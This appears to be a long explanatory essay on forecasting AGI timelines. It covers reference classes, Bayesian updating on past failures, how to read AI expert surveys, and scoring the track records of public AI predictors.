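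### Choosing the class that suits

With so many comparisons available, people can pick one that supports what they already believe. For example, one side may compare AGI to electricity while the other compares it to failed prophecies, and neither learns anything from the argument. Forecasters sometimes call this "reference class tennis."

Even the choice of starting year can change the estimate substantially. With Laplace's rule, counting from 1956 gives AGI a 2.7% chance by the end of 2028, while counting from 2000 gives 2/29, or 6.9%. Someone who thinks serious work began with AlexNet in 2012 gets 2/17, or 11.8%, more than four times the 1956 figure. The starting year matters much less if we assume AGI was hard from the beginning. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2012 only raises the chance from 0.54% to 0.63%.

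One remedy, which Davidson recommends, is to list several reference classes, work out the probability each implies, and give more weight to those that seem most relevant. This still requires judgement, but it shows where people disagree. If one person gives most weight to ambitious technologies and another to failed predictions, they can debate those weights instead of exchanging analogies.

It also helps to write down the reference classes and their weights before calculating the answer, because an evaluator may be tempted to drop a class when its number looks wrong. She can test her fairness by applying the same classes to a technology she feels differently about. If she wouldn't accept "people have predicted this before and been wrong" as an argument against a cancer treatment she hopes for, she should ask why she treats it as decisive against AGI.

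A forecaster should adjust a base rate when there is good evidence that the present case is different. Flyvbjerg allows project managers to add less than the standard amount to a cost estimate only if they can show that they would estimate significantly better than the people who ran the earlier projects. Their confidence isn't enough, because those people were confident too. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) adds that adjustments may bring back the bias the method was supposed to remove.

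Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to decide how far a prediction should move from the average of comparable cases. Suppose books of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average, but an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000. When he compares two manuscripts, he correctly predicts which will sell better 80% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so they rescale his 80% to a score of 0.6, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. He should therefore move 0.6 of the way from the average to his own estimate, which gives 8,800 copies. If he did no better than guessing, he should predict 4,000.

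This method will almost never predict something exceptional, and AGI would be exceptional. Kahneman and Tversky defend the method on the grounds that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many ordinary ones exceptional. Their argument is good for a publisher with hundreds of books but weaker for AGI, where there is one case and missing it could do far more harm than a false alarm. Still, the harm from a mistake is a reason to prepare for an unlikely event, and it doesn't make the event more likely.

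### How much the past failures prove

People have been promising AGI for seventy years without success. How much this should lower the probability that it arrives in the next two years depends on how hard AGI seemed at the start. Davidson gives the example of a traveller who has spent ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If she first thought there was a 1/2 chance of rain each day, she should now think it is 1/12. If she started at 1/50, she should only go down to 1/60, since she would have expected ten dry days anyway.

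In the same way, 70 years of failure reduce a first-trial probability of 1/2 to a 1/72 chance of AGI in the next year, but they reduce 1/1,000 only to 1/1,070. So someone who gives AGI a tiny chance by 2028 must have started out thinking it extremely hard, and the failures have barely changed her estimate. They are much stronger evidence against the view of an optimist who would have expected AGI by now. The sceptic's argument therefore justifies a low starting probability, but not keeping it low regardless of other evidence.

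The usual reply is that conditions are now different. Sarma and colleagues see real evidence about the near future in computing power trends, the amount of money investors have committed, and how predictably AI models improve as developers make them larger. But faster computers alone don't distinguish the present from the past, because researchers in 1985 could also say their machines were far better than those of 1965.

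Dismissing the old failures requires a reason to think that computers have only recently become powerful enough for AGI. Davidson considers the possibility, though he doesn't take it literally, that AGI needs roughly as much computing as a person needs to grow up. By one estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10<sup>24</sup> calculations in its first 30 years. OpenAI's GPT-3, the model with the largest training run as of September 2020, used about a third as many. On this view, no attempt before 2020 was a fair test, but every failure since then would count for more. If developers instead have to repeat all the computing done in animals' brains over the course of evolution, they need about 10<sup>41</sup> calculations, far more than GPT-3 used.

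Spending on AI is partly the same evidence as computing power, since much of the money goes to computers. An evaluator who has already counted trials by computing power shouldn't raise her estimate again because of the amount spent.

Davidson's method leaves out measured AI ability completely. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI. Now the omission may make them too low. METR's time horizons, for example, give us much more information than the fact that AGI hasn't arrived yet.

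The lower the starting probability, the stronger such evidence has to be. A chance of 2.7% means odds of 2 to 71, so to reach even odds, an evaluator needs evidence that is about 36 times as likely if AGI will arrive by the end of 2028 as if it won't. If she starts from 0.5%, she needs evidence that is about 185 times as likely.

Suppose she decides in advance to look for an AI that can run a project lasting several months without help. She thinks there is a 70% chance of seeing one by next summer if AGI is coming by the end of 2028, and a 10% chance if it isn't. Seeing one should multiply her odds by seven, raising her probability from 2.7% to about 16%. If none appears, her probability should fall to about 0.9%. Even if she sees one, she would need more evidence to reach 50%. That evidence would have to be about five times as likely if AGI is coming by the end of 2028 as if it isn't, and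 a second project much like the first probably wouldn't be enough.

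## Reading surveys of experts about dates

An evaluator who starts from a probability of 1% or 2% may reasonably ask whether people who work on AI know something that should raise it. News stories often reduce their opinions to a single year, as in PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. That year comes from the same survey that gave 2116 for full automation of labour. PYMNTS said the study was released "this month", which is when a journal published it, but the researchers surveyed had given their answers in October 2023.

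### Who answers

AI Impacts has run the survey four times, each time writing to researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The combined forecast for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey. Grace (2022), who leads the project, reported 2059 for the 2022 survey (later papers say 2060), and in 2023 the forecast fell to 2047. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, which probably explains part of the drop. But AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also notes that it recruited from twice as many conferences as in 2022, so the two surveys didn't sample quite the same population.

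AI Impacts offered $50 to each participant in its 2023 survey, and 15% of the 18,459 researchers with working email addresses answered at least one question. The low response rate skews the results only if the people who ignored the invitation think differently from those who accepted it, which they may. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI's risks never opened the survey. Sarma and colleagues mention a related concern that such surveys attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Both worried and optimistic researchers might expect AGI sooner than their colleagues do.

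AI Impacts found that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as researchers in general, but that seniority made little difference to how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was. That is somewhat reassuring, although senior researchers may still expect different dates, since this comparison only covered opinions about harm.

The fourth wave took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts released the results in 2026. The full title of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* ends with "sooner than we thought", which suggests the dates moved earlier again. Anyone who quotes 2047 today is using results from an older wave, and even the newest answers are two years old.

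### Asking for a year or for a probability

Half of the researchers had to name the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half had to give the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with settled beliefs should give consistent answers to both questions. The table shows the median answers from 2023. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports them along with the medians for full automation.

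| Target | Median answers when asked for a year | Median answers when asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation (full automation) | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Researchers who named the year when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median of 2043. Those who instead named the probability of HLMI by a given year gave a median of 30% for 2043 and didn't reach 50% until 2063. The difference is at least as large for single jobs. For automating retail salespeople, about 85% of the researchers who named a year put the 50% chance at 2043 or earlier, while those who named a probability gave a median of 50% for that year.

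The two wording effects add up. Researchers who named a year for "every task" gave a 50% chance within 20 years, while those who gave a probability for "every occupation" gave only a 10% chance within 50 years. The survey doesn't show which wording is more accurate. But an interviewer who asks a company leader when AGI will arrive uses the wording that produces earlier dates. If she asked for the chance that it arrives by the end of 2028, she would probably get a more cautious answer.

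### How thousands of answers become one year

Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs, then averaged the curves' probabilities for each year. The average for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reached 50% in 2047. Sarma and colleagues call this date a "median estimate", which sounds as if it were the middle researcher's answer. Language models drafted much of their review, so its figures are worth checking against the original surveys.

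The average and the median differ a lot when experts disagree this much. Suppose three experts give AGI a 1%, 5% and 60% chance of arriving by 2030. The average is 22%, but the median is 5%. If they give 40%, 95% and 99% for arrival by 2080, the average is 78% and the median is 95%. Averaging therefore tends to make early dates look more likely, and late dates less likely, than the middle expert thinks.

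In the survey, a minority of confident researchers accounted for much of the average probability of an early date. The average probability of full automation within ten years was 6%, although at least half of the researchers who answered that question said 0%. For HLMI, the average was 18% and the median was 10%. About 15% of the people who named a year for HLMI expected even odds within seven years, or by 2030, so confident predictions of early dates are not confined to company leaders.

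An average also changes little when a small probability becomes much smaller. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, their average is 5.5%. If the second expert lowers her estimate to 0.1%, the average only falls to 5.05%, although she now thinks the event is a tenth as likely. An alternative, the geometric mean of the odds, would fall from 3.2% to 1.0%. But Adamczewski couldn't use it here because many researchers had answered 0% or 100%, and a single answer of 0% can make the whole result zero.

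His own analysis gives equal weight to the questions about tasks and occupations and takes the median researcher's probability for each year.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, averaged | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, averaged | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

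The same answers can produce a 50% date of 2047, 2073 or 2110. (The published date for occupations, 2116, comes from a slightly different calculation.) Adamczewski doesn't claim that 2073 is correct, and has "very low" confidence that taking the median is better than averaging. He also replaced the fitted curves, which sometimes distorted what people had said. For example, one researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Replacing the curves barely changed the combined forecast.

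He is much more confident that a summary should show how far researchers disagree. The middle half of their probabilities for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. Earlier graphs had a narrow band around the average that showed only how precisely the survey had measured that average, but readers could easily mistake it for the range of opinion. A band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would have covered almost the whole graph.

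Few readers hear about this. Adamczewski looked at 20 academic works that cited the survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. A more accurate headline would be "In 2023, AI researchers disagreed widely about when machines could do all human work". For judging a prediction about 2028, the probability for 2028 is more useful than the year the curve reaches 50%. The curve behind the 2047 headline reaches 10% by 2027.

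### What LEAP's 2050 means

LEAP surveys the same people every month, so it can show whether individuals have changed their minds. It also defines "expert" more broadly. For its questions about AI in science, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, of whom 97 were research staff at think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. Less than a quarter were computer scientists. That mix may be an advantage for a question about every office job in the economy, but people who read only a headline about "AI experts" won't know about it.

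The experts' spring 2026 date of 2050 is the median of a wide distribution. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it arrives this century. The 25% describes how the forecast spreads its probability over time, not the share of experts who expect AGI by 2039.

These probabilities assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so we can multiply them by 0.8 to remove that assumption. This gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by about 2057 and 60% by 2065. The calculation is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Still, the panel's forecast is far from the AI Futures Project's, since it implies that the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is below 20%, and probably well below.

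LEAP asks when most of its panel will *agree* that AGI exists, so the forecast date will be later than the arrival of AGI if it takes a few years to convince a majority. The answer also depends on who is on the panel by then, which nobody can know for a date as far off as 2050.

The institute misreported, and later corrected, the results of a question of this kind in LEAP's first survey, in summer 2025. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched what had happened. On average, experts expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid", in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the results, reported this as "a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

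But a share of the vote is different from a chance of winning. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 23% of the vote may think the candidate has almost no chance of winning. Similarly, an expert could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and that most would not. Critics pointed this out in November 2025. One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the numbers as probabilities, but by early December the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement to describe them as the share of the panel that the experts expected to choose each scenario.

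The survey also had no scenario for progress slower than "slow", in which AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Panellists who expected less than that could only choose "slow" as the nearest match, so the results can't show how many of them there were.

The AGI question from 2026 is clearer because it asks directly for the probability of a majority, so the 80% is a real probability.

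Sarma and colleagues also cite LEAP's first survey for the claim that the median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century", such as electricity, by 2040. The original data again show more disagreement. Among experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026, only 38% considered that level most likely in 2025. The share rose to 53% in 2026, but even then the experts as a whole gave that level an average probability of just 35%, and gave another 35% to AI mattering even more.

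### Getting better answers from experts

The figures above count every expert equally, however good or bad her judgement. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to those with better judgement. Experts first answer test questions from their field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, they give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

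The organisers then score each expert on how well calibrated the ranges are and how narrow they are. Narrowness counts because an expert could otherwise be right every time by giving uselessly wide ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration is too poor. Suppose one expert's ranges contain the true value in 18 of 20 test questions, while a colleague's much narrower ranges contain it in 9. The first expert will have nearly all the influence on the final forecast, even if the second is more famous.

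Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, tested this on 33 studies. They set the weights using some of the test questions and checked the resulting forecasts on the others. Weighting beat a simple average in 26 of the studies on a measure that combined the two scores. The benefit came from narrower ranges, and the weighted forecasts were somewhat less well calibrated than the simple averages.

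The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is designed to improve experts' answers. Experts study the question and answer it privately, then see one another's anonymous answers and discuss the evidence. They then answer again in private, and the organisers combine the second answers without requiring the experts to agree.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol*. They divided 76 people into eight groups, asked them to predict 14 quantities about the Great Barrier Reef, and later compared the predictions with what happened. The combined forecasts almost always beat individual ones, and discussion improved them further, partly by clarifying what the questions meant.

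That last benefit could be valuable for AGI. If one panelist thought "every occupation" included plumbing and another had pictured only office work, they would probably find out during the discussion. Cooke's method is harder to apply because the test questions would have to be about something like next year's benchmark scores, and someone who predicts those well may not predict AGI well. The evidence for both methods comes from questions whose answers people could check, so it can't show that either improves forecasts of an unprecedented event that may be decades away.

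### Which experts to believe

Researchers who publish at AI conferences understand how AI systems work, but most are not practised forecasters. To answer questions about HLMI, they must also judge how hard it would be to automate surgery or retail, which few of them have studied.

People inside the leading AI companies may know things that other researchers don't. Many of the AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected these companies to keep their most capable models for internal use. If the companies do this, anyone who judges progress by the models they sell is looking at older technology.

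The same insiders often have money at stake, because many own shares and their companies need investors. But financial interest doesn't always favour the same message. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the leading companies believe they "could be close" to automating AI research. The signatories ask the US government to support tools for deliberately controlling the pace of development, which could cost their employers a lot of money. This makes the statement more credible than an advertisement, although describing a product as dangerously powerful can also attract investors. The statement is weak as a forecast because it gives no date or probability.

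An insider's word should count most when she reports something she has seen, such as how much of last month's research an AI did without help. Her prediction that AI will soon replace lawyers deserves less weight, since she learns little about law firms by working at an AI company. Critics have interests too. An academic who has argued for years that current methods can't produce AGI would be embarrassed to be wrong.

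Superforecasters usually have less at stake, but their record comes mostly from short-range questions, and their answers to long-range ones can conflict with each other. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes an example from a tournament on catastrophic risks. When asked directly, superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070. A model built by the research group Epoch AI produced 53% when it used their forecasts for some of its inputs. For the tournament's experts, the two figures were 16% and 65%. The model may well be wrong, but someone who accepts both the model and the superforecasters' inputs can't also accept their direct answer.

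Superforecasters have since become less sceptical. In 2026, LEAP's superforecasters, like its experts, gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, which implies about a 40% chance by their median date of 2047. Different participants and definitions might explain part of the change since the tournament. However, the Forecasting Research Institute found that between 2025 and 2026, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact about twice as much as experts did.

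No group has clearly done best at short-range forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts have often underestimated benchmark progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late predicted 2025 progress about equally well.

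### Why agreement can mislead

A hundred experts who agree seem much more convincing than one, but only if they don't all make the same mistake. Suppose that *n* equally accurate experts each make errors that have a correlation of *r* with every other expert's errors. Averaging their forecasts is then as good as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.2, a hundred experts are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones, and 2,778 experts to about 5.0. A larger survey measures average opinion more precisely, but it barely corrects an error that most of the field shares.

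Shared evidence is one source of such errors. Mowshowitz writes that many people reconsidered their dates after METR's report in November 2026. He cites two prominent reactions, the AI Futures Project's new forecast and the predictions of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. An evaluator who raises her probability because of the report, and then again for each of these reactions, counts the same measurements three times. She should count the report once and give the reactions weight only for what they add, such as private information or a check of METR's reasoning. The same applies to sceptics who all cite the same few failed predictions.

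Surveys can share errors too. Sarma and colleagues list five major surveys of experts, but three of them are waves of the AI Impacts survey with nearly identical questions. If the definition of HLMI leads respondents to forget about physical work, it probably does so in all three.

Even similar dates from separate surveys may be a coincidence. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median respondent expected a 50% chance of HLMI around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The first range includes the 2047 date from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but Müller and Bostrom used the older definition of HLMI, under which AI need only do most jobs as well as a typical person. The two earlier AI Impacts surveys also gave later dates, around 2060.

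LEAP's experts and superforecasters also gave median dates only three years apart. Both groups answered the same question in the same few weeks, and because LEAP publishes its results, they could have read each other's earlier forecasts. Murphy and colleagues designed the panel to record people's reasons as well as their predictions. If the written explanations showed that one group had relied on METR's measurements and the other on the history of earlier technologies, their agreement would be stronger evidence than if both had relied on METR.

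## Scoring the people who make the predictions

An evaluator who can't tell which expert to believe can check how each expert's earlier predictions turned out. A fair comparison needs a score that accounts for how confident each expert was. The most common is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible.

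Suppose a forecaster makes ten claims about AI, each with 90% confidence, and two come true. The penalty is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each success and 0.9² = 0.81 for each failure, so her mean score is (2 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.81)/10 = 0.65. A colleague who gave every claim a 20% chance would score (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04)/10 = 0.16. Someone who knew nothing about the claims could say 50% every time and score 0.25.

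The logarithmic score penalizes misplaced certainty more heavily. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better.

| Probability given to all ten claims | Mean Brier score | Mean logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.50 |

The penalty for a false claim is a little higher at 99% confidence than at 90% under the Brier score (0.98 instead of 0.81), but twice as high under the logarithmic score (4.6 instead of 2.3). At 100%, the logarithmic penalty is infinite. In 2025 Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". Jessica Taylor quotes him in a yearly collection of predictions that she posts on the forum LessWrong as jessicata. If 2026 ends without superintelligence and we take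 "for sure" literally, his average logarithmic penalty will stay infinite however accurate his later predictions are.

Under both scores, forecasters can expect their best result when they report the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes a claim has a 20% chance of being true should expect a Brier score of 0.16 if she says 20%, and worse scores of 0.20 if she rounds down to zero and 0.25 if she says 50%.

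Counting hits and misses ignores how confident each forecaster was. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, with a hit for predicting that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think did so with 35 points out of 42. But Yudkowsky had given this a chance of "at least 16%", in a disagreement with Paul Christiano, who gave it 8%. At 16%, Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, where lower is better. Yudkowsky was closer, but calling his forecast a hit is generous, because he may have put the odds at about five to one against.

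### How a track record can mislead

People remember striking predictions better than dull ones. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only forecasts that failed or are still open, so its readers see none that came true. AI Forecast Ledger covers "the loudest public predictions" and lists one of the five it has settled as having come true. Taylor found that most of the 2025 predictions she graded had overestimated AI, but she warns that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI in the first place. To assess one forecaster, the evaluator should pick a period and collect every dated claim the forecaster made in it.

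Independent cases are also scarce. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster makes eight claims at 90%. If the claims are independent, she will miss all eight about once in a hundred million tries. If they all depend on AI agents becoming reliable, they will succeed or fail together, and she will miss all eight one time in ten. Eight such linked failures are little more informative than one. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and when claims overlap, the forecasts that have resolved provide less evidence than their number suggests.

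Scorers also have to decide how to treat predictions that come true late. MuskOmeter's *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions* (2026), a satirical site with a usable tally, follows 94 of Musk's predictions, of which 73 are settled. Eight came true on time, 14 came true late, five came partly true and 46 failed. The site gives late predictions half credit and reports 24% accuracy. Counting only the predictions that came true on time gives 11%, and adding the late ones gives 30%. The site also estimates that Musk's late predictions take about twice as long as he promised. That average leaves out the 46 failures, some of which may still come true after a much longer delay.

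A better method is to ask for probabilities at several dates, which penalizes a forecaster for being off by a year, but much less than for being wrong at every date. Suppose she gives an event a 90% chance of happening by the end of 2025, 95% by the end of 2026 and 97% by the end of 2027. Her three Brier scores (lower is better) average 0.27 if the event happens in 2026, and 0.88 if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027.

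Overconfidence can sometimes be detected before the outcome is known. *Forecasting AI 2025 Update* (Carlini, 2025) describes asking readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. When the question was how well AI would do in a programming contest, the ranges overlapped so little that no result could fall within more than half of them.

### Predictions from the 1950s to Kurzweil

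In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". Two years later Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, predicted that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

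Simon's second prediction was clear enough to grade, and it had failed by 1985. Minsky's is harder to grade because a generation has no fixed length. The Archive allows him 30 years, but even a more generous grader would mark him wrong by now. The Archive also quotes him as promising in 1970 a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky later insisted that the magazine had misquoted him. The mathematician I. J. Good was more careful than either. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by the end of the century. This implies a probability above 50%, so his Brier score is above 0.25, but we can't say how far above.

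These quotations are famous partly because they were so bold. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a wider sample of 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whatever the decade. This suggests that many forecasters were choosing a comfortable distance instead of working out a date. The one-to-five-year predictions common now fall outside that range, so they at least don't show the same habit.

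Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that the dates experts predicted looked just like non-experts' dates, and critics of AI forecasting often repeat this claim. In 2016 Grace, of AI Impacts, traced the result to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their paper is still good evidence that people tend to place AI at certain distances in the future, but it doesn't show that expertise is useless.

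The inventor Ray Kurzweil is a useful case because he made so many dated predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009 in detail. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for that year and counted 127, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct. Armstrong then recruited nine volunteers to assess the book's predictions for the same year, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". A later group of volunteers judged more than half of the book's predictions for 2019 to be plainly false. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed several futurists' records in 2022 and found them generally wrong, Kurzweil included. He thought their reasoning was no better than their results. Luu mentions this in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, where he grades a sceptic's predictions.

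Kurzweil may have been honest when he graded his own predictions 86% correct. Forecasters who grade themselves know what they meant, so they can usually find something that resembles it.

### Musk, Amodei, Altman and Hinton

AI Forecast Ledger marks four well-known recent predictions as missed. None included a probability, so the percentages below are one possible interpretation of their wording.

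| Forecaster and date | Original wording | Probability it suggests | Brier score if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "completely obvious within five years" | 99% | 0.98 |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | "probably around the end of next year" | 60% | 0.36 |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | "we may see" | 40% | 0.16 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "In 3 to 6 months" | 80% | 0.64 |

Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that deep learning would soon outperform radiologists and that people should stop training them. AI Forecast Ledger tests this by counting radiologists, whose number in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That is a good reason to reject his advice, but his prediction was about how well the software would perform, and hospitals may keep hiring radiologists even if software reads scans better than they do. By 2021 deep learning had matched radiologists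 at some narrow tasks, such as reading mammograms, but not at the whole job, so the prediction still failed on its most natural reading. Hinton also immediately added that it might take ten years, which most retellings leave out, so he was less certain than the table suggests.

Musk gave two deadlines in one interview. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports that he expected AI smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". KSL's *Tesla's Musk predicts AI will be smarter than the smartest human* quotes him as also saying "probably next year, within two years". Taylor graded the prediction "mostly false" because AI was already ahead of people in some ways and behind in others.

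On August 31, 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) says that Musk had simply pushed back the date. That is a little unfair, because the new claim leaves out physical work and is easier to test. But the timing supports Marcus. In April 2024 Musk's predicted date was about 21 months away, and 29 months later it was still 16 months away. In *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, Mehta (2026) reports that Musk was allowing for 2028 by late September.

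In March 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, or by September at the latest (Intelligibberish, *The Prediction Reckoning*, 2026). Taylor graded the claim false "in the relevant sense" and refused to count raw lines, since a short script can generate any number of them. Readers of her post argued about whether he had meant lines or economically useful code, and whether the claim was true even at Anthropic. In October 2025 Amodei maintained that it was true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. But the original claim failed, because most people who heard "the code" in March would have thought of far more than a few companies.

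Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) titles its entry on Altman's prediction "AI Agents Will Join the Workforce in 2025", but the quotation below it begins "In 2025, we may see". He said the first agents might join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies". The first part arguably happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025. The second part is doubtful, and since the prediction needed both, a grade of "missed" is defensible. But because Altman said only "may", neither a hit nor a miss should do much to change anyone's opinion of his judgement.

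### The sceptics' record

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said that world-class AI mathematicians were likely to emerge within a year. Marcus called this "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million award, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names Schmidt as one of the few people who expected this.

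On the strictest reading, Schmidt's forecast missed by about two months, because the Millennium solution came after his deadline. But most world-class mathematicians never solve a problem of that importance, so AI had probably passed his test earlier. Marcus's phrase "pure fantasy" suggests a probability of about 1%, which gives him a Brier score of 0.98, the same as Hinton's in the table. Marcus could object that mathematicians also build theories and decide which questions are worth asking, but that would justify calling Schmidt's forecast premature or too broad, not a fantasy.

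Two other people gave probabilities for a similar achievement. Aidan McLau put a 60% chance on one of OpenAI's "o-series" models solving a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, so he scores 0.36. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. If OpenAI's solution counts, he scores 0.86, which is worse than McLau, whose prediction was about nine months too early. One question is far too few to rank them, but it shows that a prediction that turns out false can score better than a cautious one.

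Taylor includes one of her own errors. In 2023 she predicted that by 2025 AI might be able to write a 20-word sequence with certain repetitions, but would probably still fail at a similar task that people find easy. She later graded this prediction false and said she had underestimated how fast language models would improve.

Other sceptical claims held up. Marcus predicted in 2025 that by the end of the year no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. Taylor graded this correct, though he thought AI could perhaps pass the reading-comprehension task. One reader thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could probably also write the 10,000 lines of bug-free code required by another task, but Marcus would still be comfortably right. Marcus was also right to doubt Musk's 2024 prediction, and says he offered Musk a million-dollar bet on it.

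Predictions like the one about ten tasks deserve more credit than "no AGI next year". Someone who had given AGI a 5% chance every year since 1956 would have an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0025 without having learned anything about AI. Her score also wouldn't help anyone foresee the year in which she would be wrong. A sceptic's record is most informative on questions where well-informed people disagreed beforehand.

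Some sceptical claims are too vague to be proved wrong. In November 2024 the writer Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and argued that large technology companies were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu found that Meta's revenue rose by 22% in both 2024 and 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Luu concedes that someone could still argue that Meta is dying but hasn't died yet. But the growth refutes Zitron's reason for the claim. A forecaster's reasons are worth checking along with the results, because good reasoning can still lead to a wrong prediction, and a forecaster who was right for bad reasons is less likely to be right again.

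### How the AI 2027 forecasters graded themselves

*AI 2027* gives dates for many details of its scenario but doesn't give each one a probability, so a Brier score can't be calculated. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead measured the pace of real progress relative to their scenario, with 100% meaning that the two matched. In February 2026 they put the overall pace for their quantitative predictions at about 65%.

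The accuracy of the individual predictions varied a lot. The scenario predicted that AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October rather than June, as predicted. Its annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

To turn a pace into a date, we divide the predicted wait by the pace. The scenario was published in April 2025, so an event it placed 24 months later was due in April 2027. At a pace of 65%, that event would take about 37 months (24/0.65) and arrive in May 2028. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that newer data suggested a pace of about 75%, which would shorten the wait to 32 months and move the date to December 2027.

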